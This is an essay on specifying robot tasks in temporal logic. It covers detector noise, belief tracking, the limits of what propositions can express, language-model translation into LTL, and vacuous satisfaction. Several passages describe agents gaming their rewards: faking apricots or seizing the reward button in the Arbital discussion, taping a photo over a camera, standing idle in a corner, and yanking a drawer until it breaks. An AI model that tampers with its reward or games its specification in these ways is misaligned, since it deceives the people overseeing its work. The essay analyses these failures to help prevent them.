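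Most research on learning from formulas assumes correct labels. The appendix to *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), the SPECTRL paper, describes each predicate as "defined over states", so checking one requires access to the state. One of its predicates, `balance`, holds when a simulated pole leans less than 12 degrees, and the simulator provides the exact angle. Cloete and colleagues "assume access to a labeling function" that returns the true propositions for any state. Parac, Nodari and colleagues write in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) that most methods for learning reward machines assume "an oracle that perfectly detects high-level events".

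*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the labelling function as "a set of event detectors". On a physical robot, somebody has to build or train each detector. Tumova and colleagues give "There is a cup on the table" as an example of a proposition that can change without the robot doing anything, because a person may take the cup away. If this happens while no detector is monitoring the table, a label that was correct a minute ago can be wrong even though no sensor has failed.

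### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a detector wrongly reports `stored` on 1% of steps, independently at each step. If the cup never arrives during a 200-step run, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. One report is enough to satisfy `F stored`, so about 87% of these failed runs satisfy the formula.

The same detector quality affects other formulas differently. In the table, each detector has 1% rates of false detections and misses, and each entry shows the effect of one kind of error by itself.

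| Formula | Effect of false detections | Effect of missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| `F stored` | Accepts 87% of runs in which the cup never arrives | Almost never rejects a run in which the cup stays in the drawer for several steps |
| `G ¬near` | Rejects 87% of runs in which nobody was near | Accepts 1% of runs with a violation that lasts one step |
| `F G stored` | Accepts 1% of runs that end without the cup in the drawer | Rejects 1% of runs that end with the cup in the drawer |

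On a finite run, `F G stored` depends only on the last label, so detection errors at earlier steps do not affect the result. An owner who wants the cup put away would probably be happy with either `F stored` or `F G stored`, but the choice matters when the detector is imperfect. `G ¬near` cannot be replaced by a formula that depends only on the last label, because it has to cover every step. To reject fewer than 1% of good five-minute runs at one label per second, the detector for `near` can raise a false alarm on only about one step in 30,000. At ten labels per second, the limit is about one in 300,000.

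Rare events make matters worse. Parac and colleagues give the example of a simulated office with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there isn't. If the sensor fires and the robot could be in any cell, the probability that it has found a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

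If a household robot spends one second in a hundred too close to someone, a detector for `near` that is right 99% of the time, both when the robot is too close and when it isn't, will be wrong half the times it reports `near`.

### Correlated errors and persistence filters

Real errors tend to come in stretches. If false reports of `stored` still cover 1% of the time on average but come in unbroken 20-second stretches, about 10% of 200-second runs contain a false report, compared with 87% when errors are independent.

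These errors are harder to filter out, though. A persistence filter accepts a label only after it has lasted for some time. Requiring three positive labels in a row cuts the 87% to about 0.02% when errors are independent, but hardly reduces the 10% when they last 20 seconds. A 30-second filter would remove these longer errors, and the delay may be acceptable for `stored`, since a cup can sit in an open drawer for that long.

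The same filter would make the detector for `near` miss real violations. Someone who walks past the robot may be too close for only two seconds, and even a three-second filter would discard every such violation. A better approach is to let the robot back away at every alarm, however brief, and to judge the run later by a slower check of the recording. The robot then loses a little time to false alarms, but a single false alarm no longer puts the automaton in "failed" permanently.

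### Tracking probabilities instead of labels

A program can also keep a probability for each state of the automaton instead of committing to one label at each step. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward machine with uncertain labels is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. The hidden state consists of the physical state and the machine's state. An agent that acts optimally therefore has to weigh everything it has observed so far. The choice of detector doesn't change the optimal behaviour, though a good detector makes it easier to learn.

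In their running example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. They compare three ways of tracking its progress:

- The naive method uses the most likely label at each step. In one cell the robot puts the chance of gold at 60%, so after digging there it counts the gold as found, although the cell contains pyrite.
- Independent belief updating keeps probabilities but treats each label as fresh evidence. In a cell with a 30% chance of gold, its estimate rises to 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The true probability stays at 30%, because every dig in that cell brings up the same metal.
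- Temporal dependency modelling trains a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated digs add nothing.

Independent updating can easily go wrong in a kitchen. Suppose a robot's detector gives a 3% chance that the cup is inside a closed drawer. After a minute of one label per second, independent updating gives a chance of 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84%, that the cup has been in the drawer at some point, even though the robot has only looked at the drawer front.

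Li, Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in trained policies. With independent updating, the mining robot kept digging in one cell. A simulated cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer while its estimated probability that the kitchen chores were done kept rising. With the naive method, a simulated car with only a forward-facing camera often reversed through red lights. All these policies were trained on true rewards and used the estimates only as an input. A robot that computed its reward from such estimates would have a direct incentive to stare at the drawer.

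Temporal dependency modelling did about as well as an agent with the true labels in all four simulated environments, while a network with memory but no reward machine made little progress. This is strong evidence that a formula's structure remains useful when the labels are uncertain. But the method needed true rewards during training and, outside the toy mining problem, 2,000 recorded runs per environment that included the true machine state at every step. A network trained for one reward machine also doesn't carry over to another. The other two methods can use general-purpose detectors. In the traffic-light environment, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, worked nearly as well as a detector trained on the true labels.

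Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from uncertain labels. Their method samples several possible label sequences for each run and searches for a small machine that explains most of them. When the first sensor relevant to the task was noisy, the method matched a correct hand-written machine on nearly every task in two simulated worlds, while a method that ignored the noise did much worse.

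When all three relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than the hand-written one. The program stopped a run once the estimated probability that the task had ended reached 0.5. In the hand-written machine, false detections moved a little probability from the start state to the accepting state at every step, and over many steps this could end the run early. The probability built up more slowly in the learned machine. So a formula that is correct under perfect labels may not be the best one to use with a real detector.

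Their method assumes that the agent always knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. They suggest that a person could supply this information. The sensors then only have to identify the intermediate steps, which is a smaller job than the household robot's.

### Acting to get better labels

A robot that is unsure of a label can often gather more information. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) consider a drone that has to visit region 1 and then region 2 but has only a probabilistic map of where they are. Their planner combines this map with an automaton for the task and replans whenever the drone learns a new label. They point out that some earlier planners treated labels as appearing and disappearing at random, so a robot could wait forever for a label that would never appear. The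 robot that kept digging in one cell made a similar error.

The planner assumes that labels never change and that the drone sees the true labels of its own cell and at least the neighbouring ones. Taheri and Aksaray call this assumption "not restrictive" because modern sensors are accurate. They may well be right about large landmarks, but a robot can be right next to a cup in a closed drawer and still not know the cup's label.

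Shi, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks*, include the value of information in the objective. Let Z be 1 if some event of interest has occurred by the end of the run and 0 otherwise, and let Y be everything the robot has observed and done. The planner minimises

H(Z | Y) − α P(success)

where H(Z | Y) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain Z remains once Y is known, and α sets the importance of success. The event may be an intrusion that a patrolling robot should notice, or the completion of the task itself.

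For the cup, let Z be whether the cup ends up in the drawer. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of runs and can't tell which ones. The entropy of Z is then 0.47 bits. Opening the drawer again to look removes all doubt but takes time, which lowers the success rate to 88%. Looking is the better plan whenever 0.47 − 0.90α is greater than −0.88α, which holds for α below about 23. If the robot has no way to look and the weight α is below about 0.52, the best plan is to leave the cup on the counter, because then the robot is certain that it has failed. Shi and colleagues tested the method on small graph-based problems modelled on drone surveillance. The method requires a known probability model, which is rarely available for a kitchen.

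A simpler rule is to look again whenever confidence is low. In Wu and Yu (2025), *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, a network takes an image of a simulated table and assigns a confidence to each relation, such as "block A is on block B". When a confidence is too low, the planner can have the robot look closer or push an obstacle aside. The labels were mediocre, with an F1 score (which is 1 for a perfect detector) of 0.68 overall and 0.52 for "on". Yet the system completed between 88% and 94% of trials on three stacking goals, and the extra sensing accounted for an improvement of 4.7% to 10%. Apparently, a planner can work with poor labels if the confidences are a good guide to which ones may be wrong. A second look helps only if it can reveal something new, so moving the camera closer to the front of a closed drawer will not help the robot find out what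 is inside.

### Learning the symbols from verdicts

The detectors need training data. Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the method tested on simulated drawers and boxes, learned its detectors from recordings with correct labels at every moment. People would need a long time to label physical runs this way, and much less time to give one verdict per run. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a network can learn the meaning of the symbols from such verdicts alone.

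In one example, a factory must not package a product before inspecting it. The network receives a sequence of images and a label for whether the sequence obeyed the rule, but no labels for which images show packaging or inspection. For each image, it outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for every proposition. A program combines these degrees according to the formula, much as STL combines its scores, and compares the result with the label. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

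On sequences of images, the method was about as accurate as the best earlier one, which uses automata, and it scaled better to harder problems. However, verdicts can leave the meaning of the symbols ambiguous. One rule pattern in the benchmark is that A and B must not both occur in the same sequence. If a network swaps A and B throughout, every verdict under this rule stays the same, so adding more sequences can't reveal the mistake. A network that learned `stored` from verdicts on `F stored` could go wrong in a similar way. If the drawer is shut at the end of every successful run and left open in every failure, "the drawer is shut" fits the data as well as "the cup is in the drawer". To distinguish the two, someone would have to think of adding runs in which the robot shuts an empty drawer.

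### What a set of propositions can express

Better detectors do not help if the available propositions cannot express the task. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, define a complete trace as an endless list of the robot's true states, actions and observations. A task T is any set of such traces. Propositions reveal only part of a trace, so let c be the function that removes the rest. The task can be stated in terms of what remains only if

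c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

After the removal, every trace that fails the task must still differ from every trace that completes it. Otherwise, no LTL formula over those propositions specifies the task.

One of their examples is a robot in a corridor of ten cells. It can move left or right, has no sensors and may start anywhere. Its task is to visit cell 1, at the far left. If propositions can describe the true state, the formula is `F x₁`, where `x₁` means that the robot is in cell 1. No formula works if propositions can describe only actions and observations. Suppose the robot alternates right and left forever. It completes the task if it started in cell 1 but never does if it started in cell 2. A formula can't distinguish these cases, because the actions are the same and there are no observations.

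The robot can still be sure of completing the task, because nine moves to the left bring it to cell 1 from anywhere. The designer can therefore state a stricter task, such as making nine consecutive moves to the left at some point. This excludes robots that reach cell 1 by luck, but it uses only events that the robot can observe.

Conversely, some tasks can be stated over observations but not over positions. Suppose the robot has a sensor that gives its distance from the left wall but sometimes gets the sign wrong. The task "receive at least one negative reading" can't be stated over positions, because each position can produce both signs.

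Sakçak and colleagues also consider propositions about which states are possible given the robot's actions and observations. Any task that a formula can specify with these propositions can also be specified with actions and observations, but not vice versa. Formulas that use these propositions can look familiar but mean something different. For example, `F x₁` means that at some point the robot *might* be in cell 1, so the sensorless robot satisfies it with a single move to the left. They stress that whether a formula describes the world or the robot's belief "depends entirely on how the propositions are grounded".

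In the kitchen, `stored` could mean that the cup is in the drawer, that it may be there, or that the robot has seen it there. The robot can check only the last two. Replacing the true condition with a strict condition on evidence is often sensible. In the corridor, using nine moves to the left as the evidence is safe because those moves guarantee the result. In a kitchen, however, a robot may be able to produce the evidence without moving the cup.

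### Environmental goals

An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world, not the agent's sensor readings. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. The agent has a video camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as the person presses the button exactly when there is an apricot on the plate, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to deliver the apricot.

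The entry lists four ways in which this can fail. The agent might make cheap fake apricots that fool the person, gain control of the button, change how a press of the button reaches it, or take over the channel that carries the reward. The argument that a capable agent will do one of these things has four premises:

1. Training adjusts the agent according to signals from sensors or people, not according to the state of the world itself.
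2. Different states of the world can produce the same signals.
3. With enough available actions, the agent can produce the rewarded signal without the intended result, and at a lower cost.
4. Training favours the cheaper way of getting the same reward.

The first premise holds for any robot that trains on hardware. A cup that has slipped behind a closed drawer is an example of the second premise. The fourth follows from ordinary discounting. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a delivery after 60 seconds is worth 0.547, while a convincing fake delivery after 10 seconds is worth 0.904.

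The third premise depends on the agent. A small arm that can't make a fake apricot or reach the button can get the reward only with a real apricot. The problem appears when the agent has more options, and Arbital proposes a toy experiment to study this. At first, the program restricts the agent's actions, and the reward matches the presence of an apricot perfectly. The program then lifts the restriction. Some of the new actions affect parts of the environment that had never varied, and a few of these changes produce the reward more easily than a real apricot does.

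The entry predicts that an agent trained with standard methods will deliver apricots at first and later switch to the easier route. The aim is to find a method that trains the agent to use its new actions to deliver apricots more effectively. According to the entry, nobody had run the experiment, but robots trained with video judges have already shown a mild version of the problem. Some learned to open the wrong drawer when the judge scored it almost as highly as the right one.

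### More sensors and training against tampering

Adding sensors is only a partial remedy. A scale under the plate would distinguish an apricot from a photograph of one, and a second camera would reveal an object placed in front of the first. But according to the Arbital entry, each sensor adds another signal and doesn't give direct access to the apricot. If a new channel indicates whether the agent has interfered with the reward, an agent whose abilities keep growing will eventually be able to interfere with that channel too.

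This reply concerns agents of unlimited ability, so there is still a good case for using sensors with present robots. The sensors only have to make faking the result harder than achieving it. If a robot must place a red object of the right shape and weight in the drawer to satisfy them, the easiest such object to find is probably the red cup. This protection lasts only while faking remains harder, so designers need to check again whenever the robot gains new tools or access to the network that carries its sensor data.

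Designers could also train the agent not to tamper. In Arbital's version, the program repeatedly gives the agent new ways to get the reward without an apricot, and an extra signal identifies each as fake. After several rounds, the program switches the signal off and gives the agent more options. If training has worked, the agent avoids new kinds of fakes without the signal. In a note on the page, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this worth trying but worries that the agent might learn only to avoid interfering with the reward itself. If someone else tampered with the button, such an agent might stop caring whether there was an apricot.

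### Goals defined over a model

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's goal should be a function of its model of the world rather than of its sensor readings. The agent first learns the model from those readings, then evaluates possible futures within it.

This changes how the agent evaluates a plan to fake its observations. Suppose the household robot considers taping a photograph of a stored cup over its camera. A robot that maximises the number of frames showing a stored cup would rate this plan highly. A robot with a goal defined over its model would predict that the cup will still be on the counter afterwards, so it would rate the plan as a failure, even though the model also predicts that the camera will show a stored cup.

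The proposal avoids the first premise because the robot no longer chooses plans according to the signals they will produce. It works only if the model accurately predicts the consequences of tampering and the designer can specify which part of the model represents the cup. Arbital similarly suggests treating the apricot as a hidden cause of the sensor data. A method would have to identify that cause while the agent is passive, and the agent would have to keep pursuing it once it can interfere with the sensors.

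### Does an agent want its reward?

The argument can also seem to depend on the assumption that an agent trained with a reward will try to get that reward. Alex Turner disputed this in 2022. He argued that reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to it, and that the agent need not come to want it. If an agent has only ever received reward after putting apricots on plates, training may have inclined it to do that. It might then have no interest in the button, and might even avoid pressing it, since doing so could change what it cares about.

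This is a good objection to the claim that every trained agent will seek control of its reward, but it is weaker when training continues after the agent gains new options, as in Arbital's experiment. If the agent ever triggers the button by accident, the reward reinforces whatever led to the accident, whether or not the agent wanted it. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the agent still explores at random or is capable enough to avoid such accidents.

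On Turner's argument, the designer must also find out what the agent has learned from training. An agent that always received reward for real apricots in front of the camera might have learned to pursue apricots, or things that look like apricots from that angle. Both inclinations lead to the same behaviour throughout training, and the behaviour differs only when a convincing plastic apricot is easier to get than a real one.

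### Finding the cup inside a learned model

Hibbard's proposal requires identifying the cup in the robot's model. In a hand-built simulator, looking up the cup by name takes one line of code. But a learned model may represent a scene as several thousand unnamed numbers. Matching a human concept to the right part of such a model is called the ontology identification problem.

A natural approach is to show the model many videos, have people label whether the cup is in the drawer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the model's internal numbers. But at least two different functions of those numbers could fit:

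- whether the cup is in the drawer
- whether a person watching the video would say that it is

A classifier that reports what actually happened and one that predicts what people would say happened agree whenever people judge correctly. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong because the cup slipped behind the drawer, out of view. If the model represents where the cup went, a classifier that reports the cup's true location disagrees with ten labels, while one that predicts people's answers matches all 1,000, so training favours the second. A robot using that classifier as its goal would again pursue outcomes that look right to people, whether or not they are. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center described this difficulty in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge".

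The representation can also change when engineers retrain the model on new data. The model may then store the cup's location differently, and the old classifier may respond to something else. A more detailed model may have nothing that corresponds neatly to a cup. If it tracks fragments and surfaces, somebody has to decide whether a cup with a broken handle, or one that has been glued back together, still counts as a cup.

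For a single cup in a laboratory, the designer can partly fix this by using hidden sensors to record the cup's true location when the video misleads people, including in cases staged for this purpose. With the ten labels corrected, the classifier that reports the true location makes no errors and the one that predicts people's answers makes ten, so training favours the first. But the corrected labels cover only the kinds of deception that the designer staged or the sensors happened to catch, so the classifier may still accept a new kind that the robot finds.

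## Writing a formula that says what was meant

A formula can describe a different task from the one its writer intended, even with a perfect detector for every proposition. Experts make this mistake too, sometimes in texts that explain the notation.

Tumova and colleagues illustrate LTL with a robot that patrols an office and has to "avoid the epoxy floor". Their formula is `¬G epoxy`, which only requires the robot to be off the epoxy floor at some moment. The robot starts at a charging station that is not on epoxy, so it satisfies the formula immediately and could spend the rest of the day on the epoxy. The intended rule is `G ¬epoxy`.

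In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot must never visit a conference room while it is occupied. They print this clause as `G busy ⇒ ¬conference`. Here `G` ("always") applies only to `busy`, so the clause means that if the room is occupied at every moment of the run, the robot is not in it at the first moment. If the room is empty at any moment of the run, the clause lets the robot enter even while the room is occupied. The clause needs brackets, as in `G(busy ⇒ ¬conference)`.

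The missing brackets also affect the rest of the formula, which is meant to require the robot to keep visiting two offices and to visit the break room at some point. By the usual rules, "and" binds more tightly than "implies". Software that applied these rules would treat the office visits as part of the condition and accept a robot that never went to the offices.

Both slips are probably typos, and no result depends on the illustrations they appear in. A human reader can work out the intended meaning from the English beside each formula, but a program that trains or checks a robot receives only the formula.

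### How well people write and read formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such mistakes after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made an error while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then gave short translation exercises to students on a logic course and to researchers who had used LTL before.

| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
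|---|---|---|
| Students (a course of 57) | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers (29) | 28% | 15% |
| Students thinking aloud (11) | 47% | 24% |

In every group, writing formulas was harder than reading them. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". For example, `spill ⇒ F wiped`, written to mean "wipe up any spill", covers only a spill that is already there at the first moment.

Half of the first group of students, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, also misread "until", treating `p U q` as true even if q never happens. Someone who makes this mistake would read `¬stored U washed` only as a ban on putting away a dirty cup, but the formula also requires the robot to wash the cup.

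Another common mistake was to write `G red U ¬red` for a light that stays red and then goes off. A light that is off at the first moment satisfies this formula, because "until" places no condition on its left side if its right side is already true. Greenman and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the formula unsatisfiable.

Better notation may prevent some errors. Students misunderstood the operator `after`, which refers to the next state, and seemed to do better once the course renamed it `next_state`. Greenman and colleagues published their questions for use in training.

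The owner of a household robot is more likely to approve a formula than to write one. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can check a formula, using 62 participants, most of whom had little or no background in formal methods. Participants saw a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team. They chose among three answers: the specification was valid, meaning every plan that satisfied it would win the game; no plan could satisfy it; or some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

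Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants tended to approve specifications they should have rejected. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For the cup, this would mean picturing a robot that puts the cup away, noting that it satisfies `F stored ∧ G ¬near`, and never considering a robot that puts the cup away for one second and then takes it out again.

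Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The game was new to everyone, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that their percentages predict how people would check real robots. Practice on one kind of task might help a lot. Still, of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is easy for people to interpret, none had tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the resulting formulas.

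### Translation by language models

A language model can write the formula for the owner. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that leading models write valid LTL syntax more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning. No study in the review reported an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. The most extreme example involves PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but correct PDDL only 24.8% of the time.

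Valid syntax is a weak requirement because a syntax checker only tests whether the symbols are arranged in a permitted way. `G ¬near`, `¬G near` and `F near` all pass, although `F near` requires the robot to come too close to someone.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. It translated 49 of them (44%) correctly. It identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions, so most of its errors came from combining them wrongly. In the researchers' own method, the model splits each sentence into a tree of conditions and time relations, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. This method translated 88.4% of the requirements correctly. The test excluded requirements with explicit time limits because LTL is poorly suited to them, so it would not have covered an instruction to put the cup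 away within five minutes.

The answer key may also contain errors. One requirement concerns a navigation system that can use two modules at once. While it does, its angle must be a weighted average of the two modules' angles, unless it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. With shorter names for the propositions, GPT-4o's answer and the reference answer are:

- GPT-4o: `G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) ⇒ average)`
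- Reference: `G(dual ⇒ (average U (single ∨ gps)))`

"Until" requires its right side to become true eventually. A vehicle that used both modules and averaged them correctly for its whole mission would therefore violate the reference formula, but it would satisfy GPT-4o's formula, which Ma and colleagues count as wrong. "Unless" should be translated with a weaker version of "until" that allows the exception never to happen. The experts who wrote the reference formula seem to have overlooked the same property of "until" that many students did.

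More recent models do better, but the results depend heavily on the test. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. GPT 5.2 did best on a single attempt, scoring 83%. They recorded only two syntax errors among the 450 formulas, but 32 formulas left out part of the requirement, and 23 could be true even when the system violated it.

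One of the hardest requirements was to allow a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of attempts were correct, and the models often wrote a formula that required the override to be available in normal conditions but didn't forbid it in the special ones. A similar household instruction is "you may open the drawers, except when a child is in the kitchen". A translation such as `G(¬child ⇒ allowed)` still lets the robot open a drawer when a child is there. To forbid that, the owner needs `G(child ⇒ ¬opening)`.

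*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, built from 1,475 formulas, most of them generated at random, with four English wordings for each. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% to 69% correctly, depending on whether it saw examples first, and GPT-5.5 translated 63% to 67% correctly. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Some had nine nested temporal operators, which no household instruction would need. But Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48% right when the sentences were worded as instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, so complexity is not the only difficulty.

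Some of the errors come from the English sentences, which language models had paraphrased. When no model could translate a paraphrase correctly, people checked whether it still had the right meaning. They rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

Researchers also disagree about what ordinary sentences mean. Bayat and colleagues show the models an example in which a sentence of the form "if p holds, then from that point on q must always hold" becomes `p ⇒ G q`, which applies only if p holds at the first moment. The method of Ma and colleagues adds an "always" at the front by default, which would give `G(p ⇒ G q)`. If the owner asks the robot to keep the drawers shut once a child comes in, the first formula does not cover a child who arrives a minute later. The second is surely what the owner wants, but a model that wrote it would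 lose marks on Bayat and colleagues' benchmark.

Newer models have since replaced all of these and probably make fewer mistakes. But even a better model can't determine the owner's intended meaning from an ambiguous sentence alone.

Translation was by far the least reliable step in Bayat and colleagues' system. Given a correct formula of a kind it supports, their software found a controller for the robot 97% of the time, and every controller it found satisfied the formula.

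### Checking a translation

Some checks can be done without human help. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses software to test whether at least one run satisfies a translated formula and at least one run violates it. A formula that fails either test is useless as a specification. In the paper's experiments, 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference. The translator builds on a fairly old language model, so the 28% doesn't indicate how well the best models would do. The gap between the two figures matters more, because it shows how many wrong formulas can pass such tests, as `F near` would.

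#### Asking the owner questions

The other checks involve the person who gave the instruction. *ClarifySTL*, a system by Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), asks questions before it writes the formula. One model looks for missing times, numbers and conditions, and another looks for ambiguous sentences. A third writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and asks about the differences. In a human evaluation, the dialogue clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

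In their main example, the user wants a signal x₂ to decrease for the next 30 seconds if another signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150. The system asks how large the decrease should be, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. These are good questions. But the final formula is

`F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) ⇒ G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)`

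Here the 30 seconds begin at the start of the run, so if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula still restricts x₂ only during the first 30 seconds. The formula also replaces the decrease of 0.5 with a value below 0.5. Both errors arose in the last step, after the dialogue had established what the user meant, so a formula needs checking after the translation as well as before it.

#### Translating the formula back

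Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English and ask the user to confirm the translation before the software builds a controller. They use fixed rules so that the English follows the formula and not the original request. A language model that explains its own formula may repeat the intended meaning instead. It could describe `¬G near` as "the robot avoids people", much as the English beside `¬G epoxy` describes a rule that the formula does not contain. Fixed rules would give something like "it is not the case that the robot is always near a person".

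An attentive owner would notice that this is far too weak, but the capture-the-flag experiment gives reason to doubt that most owners would. Its participants did no better with English than with symbols, and they tended to approve what they saw. Fixed rules also produce convoluted sentences for long formulas.

A robot can show how it has understood both the logic of an instruction and the objects in it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes LIMP, a system that turns a spoken-style instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the relevant objects, which a person can inspect. A person can probably spot the wrong drawer marked on a map more easily than a misplaced "always" in the constraints.

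#### Showing example runs

Judging one run is much easier than judging every run a formula allows, and it requires no knowledge of formal logic. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs and letting them choose between several specifications, partly to counter the tendency to approve. The software that compares two formulas can supply the examples by searching for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. If it finds none, the formulas are equivalent; otherwise, the owner's opinion of the run rules out one of them.

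Suppose a language model has proposed two formulas for the cup:

- `F stored ∧ G ¬near`
- `¬near U (stored ∧ ¬near)`

The software finds a run in which the robot puts the cup away after 200 seconds and passes 30 cm from someone after 250. This run violates the first formula but satisfies the second. The software can then show the owner the question, "The robot has put the cup away and then passes 30 cm from you. Is that all right?" Answering no selects the first formula, and the owner doesn't have to read either one.

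This approach would also make better use of repeated attempts. Newcomb and Ochoa found that four of the six models they tested produced a correct formula at least once in five attempts for 93% of the requirements. They doubt that this helps much in practice, since choosing the correct formula normally takes someone who knows temporal logic. Example runs could let someone without that knowledge choose.

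But the comparison only reveals differences between the candidate formulas. If every candidate accepts a run in which the robot is still holding the cup inside the drawer, the software will never show the owner that case. A designer can partly make up for this by also showing the owner unusual runs that satisfy the chosen formula, such as ones an early, clumsy policy produces in simulation.

#### Learning the formula from demonstrations

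The owner could also show the robot what to do instead of describing it in a sentence. Tumova and colleagues cite methods for learning LTL formulas from demonstrations (Shah and colleagues, 2018; Chou and colleagues, 2022) and other methods for learning STL formulas or their thresholds.

Many formulas can fit the same demonstrations. Suppose the owner puts the cup away three times, passing other people at distances of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 metres. The rule "never come closer than r" fits for every r up to 0.9. Adding an example of unacceptable behaviour at 0.4 metres narrows r to between 0.4 and 0.9. To set the limit to within a few centimetres of half a metre, someone has to record runs on both sides of it, including at least one that breaks the rule. If the owner walked round the left side of the table every time, the rule "always stay to the left of the table" also fits the demonstrations.

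Someone still has to check the learned formula, which may be harder to read than a handwritten one. Siu and colleagues quote a published example that combines three conditions of the form `G[470,491](z < 1.69)`. The owner cannot tell from such a formula why the interval starts at 470 or why the threshold is 1.69.

### Satisfying a formula by doing nothing

A formula can translate a sentence faithfully and still be a bad specification. Suppose the owner tells the robot, "After you've put the cup in the drawer, close it, and never come within half a metre of anyone." A literal translation is

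`G(stored ⇒ F closed) ∧ G ¬near`

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If the robot leaves the cup on the counter, `stored` is never true, so the first clause holds throughout the run.

This is a serious fault for an agent trained to maximise the probability of satisfaction. Suppose one policy always delivers the cup, then closes the drawer in 95% of runs and keeps its distance from people in 98%. If closing the drawer and keeping its distance are independent, the policy satisfies the formula in about 93% of runs. Another policy stands in the corner of the kitchen, where someone comes too close in only 1% of runs. Training will favour this second policy because it satisfies the formula in 99% of runs.

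The owner's sentence took the delivery for granted, and the formula has to state it:

`F stored ∧ G(stored ⇒ F closed) ∧ G ¬near`

The policy in the corner now never succeeds, while the other still succeeds in 93% of runs.

The automatic tests for useless formulas would not have caught this, because some runs satisfy the original formula and others violate it. A more specific test is to replace the part after the arrow with "false". `G(stored ⇒ false)` means the same as `G ¬stored`. If a run satisfies this stricter formula too, the clause about closing the drawer never came into play. A designer can apply the test to a batch of successful runs after training, and be suspicious if all of them pass. (They would also all pass if the detector for `stored` had stopped working.)

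A test for vacuous satisfaction can't show whether anything is wrong. A robot that never spills anything satisfies `G(spill ⇒ F wiped)` vacuously, which is the best possible outcome. A person has to decide which conditions the robot is meant to bring about and which to avoid.

### Exceptions that the robot can bring about

`G ¬near` has the opposite problem, because no robot can be sure of satisfying it. Anyone can make it false by walking up to the robot, and it is false from the start if somebody is already standing nearby. The owner presumably meant that the robot must not approach people, and must back away if they approach it.

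One common remedy is to state what the robot may assume, in the form "if the assumption holds, then do the task". This creates another implication, and the robot may be able to make the assumption false.

The stuck drawer shows how. Yanking opens it half the time and breaks it otherwise, while the gentle method opens it within five minutes in 78% of runs. Suppose the designer decides that it is unfair to blame the robot for a broken drawer, and replaces the task `F open` with

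`(G ¬broken) ⇒ F open`

Yanking now satisfies the formula every time, because the drawer either opens or breaks, and the formula doesn't require the robot to open a broken drawer. The gentle method still succeeds in only 78% of runs, so the best policy under the new formula is to yank, which breaks half the drawers.

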